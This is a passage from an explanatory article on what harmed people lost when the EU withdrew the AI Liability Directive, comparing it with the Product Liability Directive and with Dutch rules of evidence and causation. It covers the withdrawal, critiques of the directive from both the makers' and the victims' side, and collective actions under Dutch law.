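### What victims lost with the AI Liability Directive

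The new presumptions do not apply to a claim that a hospital was careless. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in the European Commission's *Voorstel voor een Richtlijn van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2022), would have helped the patient with such a claim against De Linde. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that the proposal concerned tort and aimed to protect people harmed by AI as well as people harmed without it.

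| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Defective product | Fault |
| Main defendants | Manufacturers | Anyone at fault, including users of AI |
| Disclosure | All products | High-risk AI systems only |
| Effect of refusing disclosure | Presumed defect | Presumed breach of a duty of care |
| Presumed causal link | From defect to damage | From fault to the AI's output |

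Under the proposal, a victim could have asked for evidence about a high-risk system even before suing. To benefit from the presumption of causation, she would have had to establish a fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and prove that this output led to her damage. The court would then have presumed only that the fault caused the output.

The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025) reports. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also says that the proposal's position in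 Europe had always been precarious.

Dutch law governs how victims prove fault. Under Article 150 of the Code of Civil Procedure, whoever relies on a fact must prove it, unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. Article 194 lets someone with a sufficient interest demand specific data about a legal relationship to which she is a party, including one arising from a tort. Whoever holds the data can refuse for weighty reasons.

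The courts have added two rules that can help victims. A hospital accused of a mistake must give the patient enough factual information to support her case, so De Linde could not simply deny that its staff were careless. Courts also presume causation if someone broke a rule meant to prevent a specific danger and that danger then occurred. If De Linde had skipped a mandatory second reading of scans meant to catch missed tumours, it would have to make it plausible that the patient would have suffered the same harm anyway. The Supreme Court has kept this second rule narrow, and breaching a general duty to be careful does not trigger it.

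The withdrawal therefore matters less to this patient than to someone the Product Liability Directive does not help at all, such as the job applicant whom recruitment software rejected because of her origin. She has no injury and no damaged property. The proposal would have given her a right to evidence about a high-risk system, and a presumption of breach if the employer refused to provide it. She can still request the data under Article 194, but if the employer withholds it, the judge may decide what to conclude from that and does not have to presume a breach.

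### Too strict for makers or too weak for victims?

Some critics say the new rules place a disproportionate burden even on responsible companies. In *Collectieve actie in Nederland*, Guinea, Pandya and Sharma (2025) examine how the directive interacts with Dutch collective actions. They work for the think tank ECIPE. The European Justice Forum, a coalition that includes companies, commissioned their paper.

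Collective actions matter for software because one defect can reach all users at once. If a faulty update erases the photos of 100,000 people and each spends €50 on recovery, few will go to court alone. An organisation that claims for all of them could demand €5 million, which equals the damage the update caused. A maker has more reason to complain if the expense of disclosure and the uncertain outcome lead it to settle a weak claim. The plausibility test and the limits on disclosure should stop some weak claims if judges apply them strictly.

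The Dutch legislature could do little about this, because the directive generally forbids member states from making its rules stricter or more lenient. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026), the explanatory memorandum to the bill, refers to the Dutch drafting principle of "pure implementation", under which an implementing law adds nothing unnecessary.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the opposite criticism in December 2023, on the day EU negotiators agreed on the directive. In *Product Liability Directive*, Shrishak (2023) welcomed the clear statement that software is a product, but wrote that the directive "fails to protect people from harms". He also noted that only one of the two proposals had made progress.

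The directive's limits on which damage it covers support his criticism. Victims cannot claim under it for discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, although AI systems that select applicants, profile customers or assess loans are more likely to cause these harms than physical injury. Victims can still use other laws, such as the GDPR's right to compensation if a company misused their personal data. But an entrepreneur who loses a loan because a bank's software confused her with someone else cannot claim against the software's maker under the directive, and will usually have to prove that the bank or the maker was at fault.
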